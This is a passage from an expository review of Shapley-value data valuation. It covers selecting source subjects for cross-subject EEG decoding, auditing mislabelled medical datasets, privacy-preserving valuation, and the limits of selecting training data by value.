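In the flickering-light experiments, Wang and colleagues average each person's trials for a given light into one signal, filtered to bring out whatever repeats from trial to trial. They correlate each source person's signal with the target's and keep the people whose correlation is close enough to the highest. Someone can therefore be a source for one light but not for another. If no correlation exceeds 0.5, they keep everybody, because they would rather have more data than choose among poor matches.

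The decoder needs these signals anyway, so the selection adds little computation. The whole method ran much faster than an earlier one that first tested how accurately each source person's data could identify the lights. Selection raised accuracy only slightly, from 60.1% to 61.8% on the dataset of 35 people and from 47.0% to 48.2% on one of 70 people, averaged over signals lasting 0.2 to 1 second.

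In *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) study motor imagery, in which people imagine moving their left or right hand. They pass everyone's recordings through LaBraM, a neural network pretrained on about 2,500 hours of brain recordings, and measure the distance between people's outputs. They then train a smaller network on data from the source people closest to the target, while adjusting the network to make source and target signals look alike. The method needs no labels for the target's recordings.

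Unlike the Parkinson's study, this study compares the selected source people with random groups of about the same size. With ten targets and a pool of 42 source people, training on the closest quarter of the pool gave an accuracy of 77.3%, while five random groups gave between 69.6% and 75.2%. Using the closest half lowered accuracy to 72.6% and took far longer, because training time grows roughly with the square of the number of source people.

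Selecting source people made less difference in two smaller experiments, with pools of eight and nine. It added only 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points to the full method, probably because the adjustment step already reduces the influence of poor matches. Without that step, results were 2.0 and 4.3 points lower with the whole pool than with the six closest people.

Wu and colleagues also trained on one source person at a time to see whether closer people were better sources. The average rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.30 in one dataset and −0.27 in the other, so closeness helped only modestly. For six of the 19 targets, the correlation wasn't negative, and for one it was +0.87, so the more distant people were generally better sources for that target. Wu and colleagues suggest that LaBraM may pick up differences in recording equipment. Concept shift is another possible reason,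 since a distance measured without labels can't reveal it.

Other results give less support to choosing sources by similarity. In *Source Data Selection for Brain-Computer Interfaces based on Simple Features*, Heskebeck, Bergeling and Bernhardsson (2024) chose a single source person for each of 98 targets, who imagined moving their hands or their feet. Testing every source person would take too long during calibration, because aligning their data with the target's requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each pair. They therefore used each selection method to pick six candidates, tested those, and kept the best. Picking the six people whose average signals were closest to the target's was not significantly better than picking six at random.

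A small neural network did better, predicting how well each source-target pair would work from 18 features, including several distances, how widely each person's signals varied, and the accuracy of a model trained on the source person's own data. But even testing everybody to find the best source person for each target improved accuracy by only 2.08 percentage points on average over using the best of six random candidates.

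The same study found that the people whose data helped the largest number of others were only average at benefiting from other people's data. Shapley values can capture this asymmetry because they measure each source person's effect on a particular target, whereas a distance is the same in both directions.

In *Rotation-based metric on the Riemannian manifold of SPD matrices*, Heskebeck, Bernhardsson and Bergeling (2026) try to explain why some pairs fail. Their alignment method rotates the source person's data towards the target's, but rotation can't remove some differences. They compare this with turning a globe, which can change a city's longitude but not its latitude. Their "pole ratio" measures the equivalent of latitude on a scale from 0 to 1, and data from two people with different pole ratios can never be fully aligned.

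Heskebeck and colleagues tested this on seven two-class tasks from public datasets. Pairs whose pole ratios differed by at most 0.2 did about 11 percentage points better on average than pairs that were further apart. The effect was much smaller among well-matched pairs, where those that differed by at most 0.05 did only about one point better than those that differed by between 0.05 and 0.1. Most comparisons were statistically significant, but the tests treat every pair as independent even though each person appears in many pairs. They conclude that the measure helps avoid poor sources but doesn't identify the best one. On a dataset where most people had similar pole ratios, choosing a source at random worked fairly well.

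Similarity is therefore a way to shorten a long list of source people with little computation, especially when those people differ a lot. But it scores each person separately, so it can select two people with nearly identical data even if the second adds nothing. Shapley values account for that overlap, and a team could compute them exactly for a shortlist of five. None of these brain–computer interface studies does this. Xue and colleagues do, but they then convert the values into nearly equal quotas, so their results don't show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

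## Explaining predictions and auditing datasets with the values

The Parkinson's researchers used values to choose training data. A team can also use them to check data it already has, because a record that makes the model worse may contain a mistake, and to explain a prediction by identifying the training records behind it. Researchers have tested error-finding much more thoroughly than explanation.

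### The audit procedure

An audit of a labelled dataset has six steps:

1. Set aside a validation set and a test set, and ask experts to check the validation labels.
2. Compute the Data Shapley value of every training instance, using performance on the validation set as the utility.
3. Inspect the instances with the lowest values, mixed with others chosen at random. The inspectors should not know the values or the existing labels.
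4. Correct the wrong labels, remove unusable instances, and keep those that are accurate but unusual.
5. Retrain the model, using the validation set to settle any remaining choices, such as how many instances to remove.
6. Compare the old and new models on the test set, which has played no part in the earlier steps.

The random instances in step 3 show how common errors are in general. If inspectors find 20 errors among the 100 lowest-valued instances and 20 among 100 random ones, the values haven't helped them find errors.

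Errors in the validation labels can make an audit flag correct training labels. Suppose a hospital has recorded mild cases of a disease as healthy throughout its validation set. Training records that correctly label mild cases as diseased will then tend to get low values, and the audit will flag them as suspicious.

Many studies remove the lowest-valued instances without inspecting them. This is quicker, but it discards instances that only need a new label and treats rare cases like mistakes.

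### Detection curves and removal curves

To draw a detection curve, researchers change some labels, inspect the instances from lowest value to highest, and count how many of the changed labels they have found at each point. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, they would find about 20 of the wrong labels by inspecting 200 instances at random. With a perfect ranking, they would find all 100 in the first 100 inspections.

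Ghorbani and Zou drew these curves for the three datasets in their label-error experiment:

| Data | Model | Training instances | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, spam or genuine | Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 3,000 | 600 |
| Photographs of five kinds of flower | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 100 |
| Images of shirts and T-shirts | Small neural network | 1,000 | 100 |

They computed the values with a separate set of 1,000 instances. In all three cases, Data Shapley found the changed labels with fewer inspections than leave-one-out or random checking. They also damaged inputs instead of labels, adding visual noise to 100 of 1,000 pictures of dogs and fish. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy pictures fell compared with that of the clean ones.

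A later comparison was much less favourable to Data Shapley. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, changed 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and measured the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled instance has a lower value than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the nine datasets where retraining was feasible, sampled Data Shapley scored between 0.47 and 0.55, while exact nearest-neighbour values scored between 0.57 and 0.97. Wang and colleagues attribute Data Shapley's low scores to inefficient sampling and the randomness of retraining. Precise values for a simple stand-in model can therefore be more useful for finding errors than noisy values for the model of interest.

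Both experiments used random label changes, which are probably easier to find than real mistakes. People tend to mislabel ambiguous cases, whereas a random change can label obvious spam as genuine email.

A removal curve tests the values without requiring known errors in the data. The researchers remove instances in order of value, retrain the model after each batch, and plot its accuracy on held-out data. If the values are informative, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-valued instances are removed first. Removing the lowest-valued instances first should raise accuracy until the useful data start to run out.

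Ghorbani and Zou tested this with medical records from the UK Biobank. For each of two cancers, they trained a logistic regression on 1,000 people, half of whom were diagnosed within two years of their visit. They used another 1,000 people to compute the values and another 1,000 to draw the curves. With all the training data, the models were 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Removing the most valuable people sharply reduced accuracy, and removing the least valuable improved it.

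They also used the values to decide whose data to collect next. A random forest learned to predict a person's value from their characteristics and diagnosis, and then scored 2,000 new candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted values improved the model faster than adding people at random, and adding those with the lowest could make it worse.

A removal curve tests the ranking as a whole. It can't show that a particular record is faulty, or that the values are the right size for dividing a payment. It can also look impressive just because the highest-valued instances all belong to a rare class. Removing them will hurt the model, but removing random instances of that class might hurt it too.

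### What radiologists found among low-value X-rays

In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) looked for real errors in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays. Its creators had used software to extract the labels from medical reports, and researchers already knew that many of the labels were wrong.

The team selected 2,000 training images, 200 of them labelled as pneumonia, along with 500 validation images and 610 test images. About half of the validation and test images had pneumonia labels. An existing neural network, CheXNet, turned each image into 1,024 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to predict pneumonia. The team estimated each training image's value with truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, using validation accuracy as the utility.

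The values were negative for 41.5% of the training images. Removing the lowest-valued images improved test accuracy and recall (the share of pneumonia cases the model detects). Removing the highest-valued images made the model worse. Removing images at random or by their leave-one-out values had little effect on accuracy. The values were highly correlated with those computed using features from a different network, a small neural network instead of logistic regression, or new validation images.

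Three radiologists then relabelled 300 images without knowing their original labels or their values. The table compares the original labels with the radiologists' majority vote:

| | 100 lowest values | 100 highest values | 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally labelled "pneumonia" | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Wrongly labelled "pneumonia" | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled "no pneumonia" | 52 | 0 | 16 |
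| All wrong labels | 65 | 22 | 20 |

Errors were about three times as common among the lowest-valued images as among random ones. This is better evidence than the rise in test accuracy, because the test labels came from the same unreliable source as the training labels. But if the random sample was representative, the training set contained about 400 errors, and an audit of just the 100 lowest-valued images would have found only a sixth of them.

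High-valued images weren't reliably labelled either, but all 22 of the mislabelled ones showed some abnormality. Ten had the cloudy patches that can indicate pneumonia, and the others had different problems, such as a mass in the lung. By contrast, 11 of the 13 low-valued images with wrong pneumonia labels were completely normal. Tang and colleagues suggest that, because there were so few true pneumonia cases, training the model on images of other diseased lungs under the same label helped.

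The mix of labels probably explains part of the result. Only 10% of the training images had pneumonia labels, compared with half of the validation images, so the model would tend to predict pneumonia too rarely. Almost any plausible extra pneumonia image would help correct this, which may be why all 100 of the highest-valued images had pneumonia labels. The study compares the values only with leave-one-out and with random removal from the whole training set. Removing pneumonia images at random would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from losing that class.

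Tang and colleagues also suggest that low values indicate poor image quality, because six of the eight images that cut off part of a lung had negative values. This is weak evidence, since roughly half of all 300 images had negative values.

### Removing people from an Alzheimer's study

People with mild cognitive impairment have memory or thinking problems that don't yet interfere with everyday life. Some develop Alzheimer's disease, while others remain stable. In *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection in Alzheimer's disease*, Bloch and Friedrich (2021) trained models to predict who would progress and treated each person in the training set as a player.

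The data came from 719 people in a North American study, with 467 for training, 108 for validation and 144 for testing. An external test set contained 28 people from an Australian study. The models used brain volumes from MRI scans, age, gender, cognitive test scores, and the number of copies each person had of ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

Bloch and Friedrich estimated the values using random forests, and used the validation set to choose how many people to remove. They then trained ten forests on the remaining people and averaged their accuracy:

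| People removed | Number removed | North American test set | Australian test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.64% | 61.79% |
| Chosen at random | 41 | 63.47% | 58.57% |
| Lowest leave-one-out values | 23 | 63.33% | 61.79% |
| Lowest Data Shapley values | 134 | 66.25% | 60.36% |

Always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct for 55.56% of the North American test set and 57.14% of the Australian one.

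When every method removed 150 people, Data Shapley also did best on the North American data, with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for leave-one-out and 61.1% for random removal. On the Australian data, its accuracy was 58.9%, below random removal at 61.8% and leave-one-out at 62.1%.

All these differences involve very few people. The improvement from 62.64% to 66.25% means about five more of the 144 test patients were classified correctly, and the fall on the Australian data means less than half a person fewer, averaged over the ten forests. When Bloch and Friedrich used the same values to select data for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, accuracy rose on both test sets, from 62.01% to 65.90% and from 60.00% to 61.79%. The Australian group is too small to show whether the selection helps or harms predictions for people outside the original study.

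The study also shows why the highest point on a test-set curve is a poor basis for choosing how many subjects to remove. Random removal's best result, 67.01%, was higher than Data Shapley's 66.25%, but it came from removing 449 of the 467 training subjects and training on the remaining 18.

### Errors or unusual patients?

To find out which people had high values, Bloch and Friedrich trained random forests to predict each person's Data Shapley value from the characteristics that the original model used. They fitted one forest to the people who had remained stable and another to those who had progressed, then used SHAP to see which characteristics affected the predicted values.

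High values generally went to people who fitted the usual pattern, such as those with good memory scores who remained stable and those with poor scores who progressed. Some associations were harder to explain. With values based on logistic regression, people who progressed had higher values if they had a larger right thalamus, although Alzheimer's usually shrinks the brain. These patterns are only as reliable as the second model's predictions, and they don't show that a characteristic caused a high value.

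The stable person with the lowest value was 65.7 years old, with poor memory scores and two copies of ApoE ε4, and would seem likely to progress. A forest trained on all 467 people gave this person a 26% risk of progressing, while a forest trained without 134 low-valued people, including this one, gave a risk of 80%. Part of the increase may come from removing this person's own record, because the original forest was trained on it with the label "stable".

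We can't tell from the low value whether the label was wrong. Bloch and Friedrich counted people as stable if their diagnosis never changed, but some of them had their last diagnosis less than five months after their first visit. A person with such a short follow-up might have progressed later, which would make the label premature. Someone who stayed stable through a long follow-up would be a real exception that the model ought to learn from. An inspector could distinguish these cases by checking the follow-up dates.

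Removing real exceptions from the training set can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it less accurate for similar patients. Suppose a test set has 90 typical patients and 10 unusual ones. Before the removal, the model is right about 63 typical patients and 6 unusual ones. Afterwards, it is right about 68 typical patients and 2 unusual ones. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 70%, but accuracy for the unusual patients falls from 60% to 20%.

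Bloch and Friedrich warn that their method increases the risk of selection bias, which would limit the model to a narrower group of patients. Racial minorities had lower values in Ghorbani and Zou's hospital data, so automatically deleting low-valued groups could also leave a model with even less information about them.

Rare groups don't always get low values, though. In the face-photograph experiment, the most valuable images were of women, who were scarce in the training data but made up about half of the target data. An auditor therefore needs a validation set with enough people from every group the model will serve, and should report test accuracy for each group separately.

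### Explaining one prediction

To explain a single prediction, an analyst can use the probability that the model gives to its chosen output as the utility. A positive value means that the training instance raised this probability on average over the possible coalitions, and a negative value means that it lowered it.

Of the three voice recordings in the nearest-neighbour section, the nearest and farthest support the prediction of Parkinson's, with values of 0.833 and 0.333, and the middle one opposes it, with a value of −0.167. But the classifier copies the label of the nearest recording, so the other two don't affect its prediction. The farthest has a positive value because it would have led to the same prediction in some smaller training sets, including the one where it was the only recording.

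This classifier is so simple that we can easily see what the values leave out about how it makes predictions. With a neural network, a high value might show that training on a certain X-ray tends to raise the predicted probability of pneumonia, but not whether the network learned from a cloudy patch in the lung, the brightness of the image, or a mark left by the scanner.

Answering that requires another method, so Tang and colleagues used heatmaps to see which parts of an X-ray CheXNet associated with pneumonia. For 45 of the 52 low-valued images with wrong "no pneumonia" labels, the heatmap highlighted areas of the lung that suggested pneumonia. The images' features therefore seemed to contradict their labels, which could explain the low values. But the heatmaps show how CheXNet responded to the images, while the values describe the logistic regression that the team trained on CheXNet's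 features.

Readers also need to know whether the utility is based on the predicted label or the correct one, because the signs of the values have different meanings when the model is wrong. If the model classifies a healthy patient as ill, a utility based on the correct label gives negative values to the training instances that pushed the model towards "ill", because they made the correct answer less likely. This version is useful for tracing mistakes, but it can't be computed for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

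A short list of the highest-valued instances can also mislead. One instance with a value of 0.05 would top the list even if 1,000 ordinary instances with values of 0.0005 each contributed ten times as much in total. Adding up the values of similar instances better shows where the support came from.

An analyst can test an explanation by removing the highest-valued cases for a prediction, retraining several times, and checking how much the prediction changes. Repeating the test with the same number of random cases, and then with cases that resemble the patient, would show whether the values identify influential cases better than chance or similarity does. For a model already in use, In-Run Data Shapley has the advantage of tracking that model's own training, but its values still measure how much each instance contributed, not why.

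### What values can reveal about people

Showing a doctor the records behind a prediction discloses other patients' data. The values alone can also reveal private information, because each person's value depends on everyone else's data. In the three-patient example, B's value is 0.233 if A takes part and 0.5 if A doesn't. If B can work out both numbers, B can tell from the value whether A is in the dataset. In a study of people with Parkinson's, that would also reveal A's diagnosis.

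A membership inference attack tries to work out whether someone's data are in a training set. Wang and colleagues tried one using nearest-neighbour values on nine datasets, with eight choices of k for each. The attack's AUROC was 0.765 at best, and above 0.65 in only eight of the 72 tests. They didn't try to find the strongest possible attack, so these results show that the values can leak information, but not how much.

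Several people could learn more by combining their values. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) adds that unusually large values can identify rare or influential records, and that repeated releases can reveal more. *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that people whose data are known to be valuable could become targets for fraud.

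*SHAPr* (2021) uses a record's Shapley value to measure how vulnerable the record is to membership attacks. A record that never changes the utility gets a score of zero, meaning no risk. This score can be misleading if the utility isn't sensitive enough, because a record might leave the number of correct predictions unchanged but still shift the model's probabilities, which an attacker could use.

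### Private versions of the values

Differential privacy limits how much any released result can depend on one person's record. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of a result by at most 11%. If ε is 1, the probability can be up to 2.7 times as high. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect one record could have on the result.

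This conflicts with data valuation, because the values measure the effects of individual records. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a set of handwritten digits and re-estimated the Data Shapley values. With values estimated from sampled orders, the largest change was 4.6 times the size of an average value. Some of that change may be sampling noise, but adding enough noise to hide it would overwhelm most of the values.

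Watson and colleagues developed the first differentially private version of Data Shapley. Their method mostly samples small coalitions, so that any other person's record has little chance of affecting a given value, and then adds noise. With ε = 1, the rank correlation between the private and ordinary values was 0.61 on a census dataset and 0.89 on a diabetes dataset. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. It requires a learning algorithm, such as suitably regularised logistic regression, whose output changes only slightly when any one record changes.

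Wang and colleagues instead changed the model to a threshold classifier, which uses all the training instances within a fixed distance of a case rather than the k nearest. An instance's Shapley value then depends on only three counts from the rest of the data: the total number of instances, the number within the distance, and the number of those with the right label. One person can change each count by at most one, so a modest amount of noise is enough to protect that person's privacy.

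With ε = 0.1, these private values found changed labels with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 without noise. Adding the required noise directly to ordinary nearest-neighbour values reduced their AUROC to about 0.5. Because the same noisy counts are used for everybody, people also can't defeat the protection by comparing their values.

Another option is to train the model itself with differential privacy. Fu and colleagues did this with a small image-recognition network and computed in-run values from the saved training steps. For a given prediction, only 39% to 52% of the 100 highest-valued training images were also in the top 100 without the privacy noise. A related score was only slightly worse at finding mislabelled images. Private values may therefore be good enough to guide an audit but too unreliable to show which training images influenced a single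 prediction.

These guarantees mostly cover settings where each person sees only the value of their own data. Fu and colleagues explain that the guarantees generally don't make it safe to publish everyone's values, because each value would also reveal something about the person it belongs to. The validation data need separate protection, since Wang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the training data.

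## When the values mislead

Adding noise for privacy makes the values less accurate on purpose. Exact values can also lead a team to a poor decision. In the three-patient example, A and B had the highest values, but pairing them with each other gave a worse result than pairing either one with C.

### Choosing data by rank

Picking the highest-valued instances assumes that the sum of a group's values indicates how well a model trained on that group will perform. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* shows that this assumption can fail badly. A game with 20 players has over a million utilities, one for each subset of players, and the Shapley calculation condenses them into 20 numbers, so very different games can produce identical values.

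The paper gives an example with three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the first scenario, each owner has data from a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data from the first two sources, and owner 3 has data from the third. The utility is the share of validation cases that the model gets right.

| Coalition | No overlap | Owners 1 and 2 overlap |
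|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 or owner 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 with either of the others | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a value of 1/3 in both scenarios. A buyer who can afford two datasets could choose any pair in the first scenario but should avoid pairing owners 1 and 2 in the second. The buyer can't tell from the values which scenario applies.

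The paper proves a more general limit on judging, from the values alone, whether one group of instances is more useful than another. For any method of judging, the worst-case probability of being right when the first group is at least as good, plus the worst-case probability of being right when the second is better, can't exceed 1, the total that tossing a coin achieves. The proof constructs two utility functions that give the same values but rank the two groups in opposite ways. Anyone who picks the second group with probability p on seeing those values is right with probability p under one function and 1 − p under the other. The result also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

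This worst case covers every possible utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* makes this objection and points out that selecting by value works well on some real tasks.

### When selection by rank works

One favourable case is a dataset that mixes clean and faulty instances. If k instances are clean, and swapping a faulty instance for a clean one never lowers the utility, then the k highest-valued instances are the best possible subset of size k. This helps explain why Data Shapley is better at removing wrong labels than at choosing among good data.

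*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* also identifies a whole class of utilities for which selection by value is optimal at every group size. They have the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum covers the members of S and f never decreases. Each instance has a fixed weight regardless of its companions, and only the total weight matters. A kernel classifier, which lets training instances vote in proportion to their similarity to a new case, has such a utility when the score is whether it classifies one validation case correctly. Each instance adds a fixed amount for or against the right label.

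The patient example falls outside this class. C lowers the utility when it joins the target's data alone, which would require a negative weight, but raises it when it joins A, which would require a positive one.

An analyst can test how close a real utility comes to this form. Estimating the values already requires scoring thousands of coalitions, so the analyst reuses those scores to fit a small neural network restricted to the form above. The analyst then predicts the scores of other coalitions and calculates

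residual = average squared prediction error / variance of the scores

A residual of 0 means the network fits perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than always guessing the average score. A low residual suggests that selection by value will work. A high residual is inconclusive, because selection by value also works for some utilities outside the class.

The paper links the residual to how much the score changes when the training data change slightly. Let c be the correlation between a random coalition's score and its score after each training instance is switched in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The lowest achievable residual is at most (1 − c)/(1 − ρ²), which suggests that stable learning algorithms are better suited to selection by value. However, c cannot exceed ρ, so this bound is never below 0.5, and the analyst still has to measure the residual.

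In experiments with logistic regression, the highest-valued subsets of clean datasets were only slightly better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse. They fell well short of the best of 50,000 random subsets. After the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the highest-valued subsets matched or beat the best random subset.

The researchers also created 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped. Selections were better when the residual was lower, whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the data. They tested the selections on the same validation cases they had used to compute the values, so the selections might do worse on new cases. They are less confident about using the residual to compare datasets from different fields.

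### Combining the values case by case

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH, which uses each instance's values for individual validation cases instead of its average value. The average doesn't show which cases an instance helps with. Two instances with the same average may help with the same cases or with different ones, and it is worth keeping both only if they help with different ones.

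The method assumes that adding an instance to different coalitions can either correct the prediction for a given case or make it wrong, but never both. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that the sum of a group's values for one case is a good predictor of whether the model will get that case right. They report few violations of it in their data.

NASH adds up the selected instances' values for each validation case, passes each sum through a function with diminishing returns, and adds the results. Suppose a team can keep two of these three instances:

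| Instance | Value for case 1 | Value for case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary selection keeps X and Y, whose values total 0.8, compared with 0.7 for X and Z. If the function is a square root, X and Y score √0.8 = 0.89, while X and Z score √0.4 + √0.3 = 1.18. The team would then keep X and Z and cover both cases.

The algorithm builds the selection one instance at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most, and takes little extra computing time once the values are available. The researchers report substantially better selections across various datasets and models. The method handles redundancy well, but it could still fail on data like C's. C's recordings would break the consistency assumption if they worsened the prediction for a case when used alone but improved it when used alongside A's.

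### Different values from a different random seed

Training a neural network twice on the same coalition usually gives two different scores. *Data Banzhaf* measured how much this affects the values of CIFAR-10 images, using five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Data Shapley values, so a second run would have produced an almost unrelated ranking. For Banzhaf values, the correlation was 0.856.

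One solution is to train several models on each coalition and average their scores, but this multiplies an already large amount of computation. In-run values avoid the problem because they are calculated for one particular training run. Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley instead change how much weight each coalition size gets.

There is a simple way to compare these rules. To value an instance, choose a probability t, let each of the other instances join a coalition with probability t, and record the instance's marginal contribution. Averaging over many such coalitions gives a different value depending on how t is chosen. In the patient example, the results are:

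| Rule | Choice of t | Value of A and of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Data Shapley | Anywhere from 0 to 1, with equal probability | 0.233 | 0.033 |
| Data Banzhaf | Always 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | Usually close to 0, with an average of 1/17 | 0.387 | −0.078 |

The numbers 16 and 1 set the shape of the probability distribution for t. In a dataset of 200 instances, this version of Beta Shapley uses coalitions of about 12 instances on average, while Data Banzhaf uses coalitions of about 100.

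Both rules are semivalues, so they keep every axiom except efficiency. The Beta Shapley values in the table add up to 0.70, although the total improvement is 0.5. Neither rule puts C among the top two, but C's value is positive under one rule and negative under the other, so changing the weights can alter conclusions as well as reduce noise.

### What the alternatives gain

*Data Banzhaf* justifies its choice of weights by their safety margin. Suppose that one instance is better than another by at least τ, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest error in the utilities, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, that could reverse the ranking of the two instances. With 20 instances, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Data Shapley and 512τ for Data Banzhaf. No other semivalue has a larger margin.

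Twenty instances have more than a million coalitions, so if every utility is off by an amount σ, the overall error is 1,024σ. The Banzhaf ranking is therefore guaranteed not to change for σ up to half of τ, and the Shapley ranking only for σ up to about an eightieth of τ. Both limits assume that the errors combine in the most damaging way, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

Banzhaf values are also easier to estimate. The analyst forms coalitions by tossing a coin for each instance, trains a model on each coalition, and calculates

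value of i = average score of coalitions with i − average score of coalitions without i

Every trained model then helps estimate every instance's value. The paper proves that this simple difference of averages doesn't work for any other semivalue.

A stable ranking is useful only if it is also informative, and here the results are mixed. The researchers trained neural networks on 13 datasets, using higher-valued examples more often. Data Banzhaf had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on 11 of them and beat Data Shapley by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also describe Data Banzhaf as the best method overall for finding flipped labels, but its average F1 score was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Data Shapley. It did better than Data Shapley on eight datasets and much worse on two, including a fraud dataset where it scored 0.47 and Data Shapley scored 0.65.

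Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley on 15 datasets with logistic regression, which has little or no training noise. They flipped 10% of the labels to test error detection. In a separate test, they trained models on a quarter of the data, favouring high-valued instances:

| Method | F1 score for finding flipped labels | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
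| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.409 | 73.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Random choice | not tested | 72.2% |

Beta Shapley also did best at finding real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. But its F1 score was only 0.225, so it missed most of the errors or mostly flagged correct labels. Data Shapley was slightly better for deciding which instances to remove from a full dataset, probably because removal depends more on what instances contribute to large coalitions.

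Relying on small coalitions can make rankings sensitive to how the analyst scores coalitions too small to train a model. Diehl and Wilson found that changing this score could move Shapley rankings a great deal but hardly changed Banzhaf rankings. Beta Shapley (16, 1) gives those coalitions even more weight than Data Shapley does, so it is probably more sensitive to the score. Between 2% and 5% of instances could be inside or outside the lowest-valued tenth, depending on which of the utilities Diehl and Wilson tested was used.

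### Noise in the validation set

Changing the validation data can shift the values even when the training data and the model stay the same. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* tests this by adding random noise to the features of the validation cases without altering their labels. The researchers computed nearest-neighbour Shapley values with k = 5, using an artificial dataset and six real ones on subjects ranging from speech sounds to credit-card defaults. As they added more noise, the values moved closer to zero, their average fell, and fewer training instances had positive values.

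The noise changes which training instances are nearest to a validation case. The values shrank almost to zero for a case near the boundary between two classes, where the nearest neighbours have mixed labels, but kept their signs and most of their spread for a case far from the boundary.

The researchers then used two validation cases at a time and counted how many training instances no longer had positive values. The count was about 700 when both cases were far from the boundary, and about 500 and 300 for the other two combinations. They conclude that cases far from the boundary cause most of the loss of positive values. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three pairs of cases. If the paper lists the last two figures in the same order as its combinations, the count was about 500 for two boundary cases and about 300 for a mixed pair, which doesn't fit the conclusion.

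The efficiency axiom also requires part of the shift, because classifiers usually do worse on noisy inputs and so there is less improvement to share. Suppose 1,000 training instances raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, so their average value is 0.0004. If noise reduces the final accuracy to 80%, the average must fall to 0.0003. The lower average is right only for a model that will face noisy inputs. The study reports averages, spreads and counts, but not how much the ranking changed, so it doesn't show whether the noise would lead a team to keep different data.

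The researchers propose a correction with four steps:

1. Average each training instance's values over the boundary cases, and separately over the other cases.
2. Stretch each set of averages around its mean until its standard deviation matches the one from clean validation data.
3. Combine the two sets in proportion to the number of cases in each.
4. Add the same constant to every value, so that the share of positive values also matches the clean data.

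The corrected values had nearly the same spread and number of positive values as the clean ones. This is unsurprising because the correction adjusts the values to match on those measures. It also requires the clean values, and anyone who has those could use them instead. The correction might be useful if the owner of a private validation set released noisy cases along with a few summary statistics from the clean ones.

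A more ordinary problem is a validation set that is too small, which analysts can check for without a clean baseline. An instance's value is an average over validation cases, so its standard error is the standard deviation of its values across those cases divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 100 cases and a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.002, five times the average value of 0.0004 in the example above.

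### Gaps in the data and underrepresented groups

Practitioners make many choices before valuing data, such as how to handle missing entries. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, used nine tabular datasets to test how this choice affects the values. They deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries and handled the gaps in 12 ways, including dropping incomplete rows and inserting the column's average. They then computed leave-one-out, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, Gradient Shapley and Banzhaf values.

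The rankings depended on how missing data was handled, whichever valuation method was used. In one example, from a survey of contraceptive use, truncated Monte Carlo was used to rank the data twice, once after dropping incomplete columns and once after estimating the missing entries from the other columns. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, so they agreed on the order of about 66% of pairs, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings.

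Dropping columns is a drastic change, though, because it takes information away from the model. Sampling error may also explain some of the disagreement. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but their test checks whether two rankings are related at all, so a significant result shows partial agreement. The study gives good reason to think preprocessing matters, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much.

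In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs succeeded, and both Shapley methods gave lower values to the rare failures. Removing low-valued instances therefore made failures rarer. Across the nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% usually made the classes less balanced. CS-Shapley, which scores an instance's effect on its own class separately, changed the balance less.

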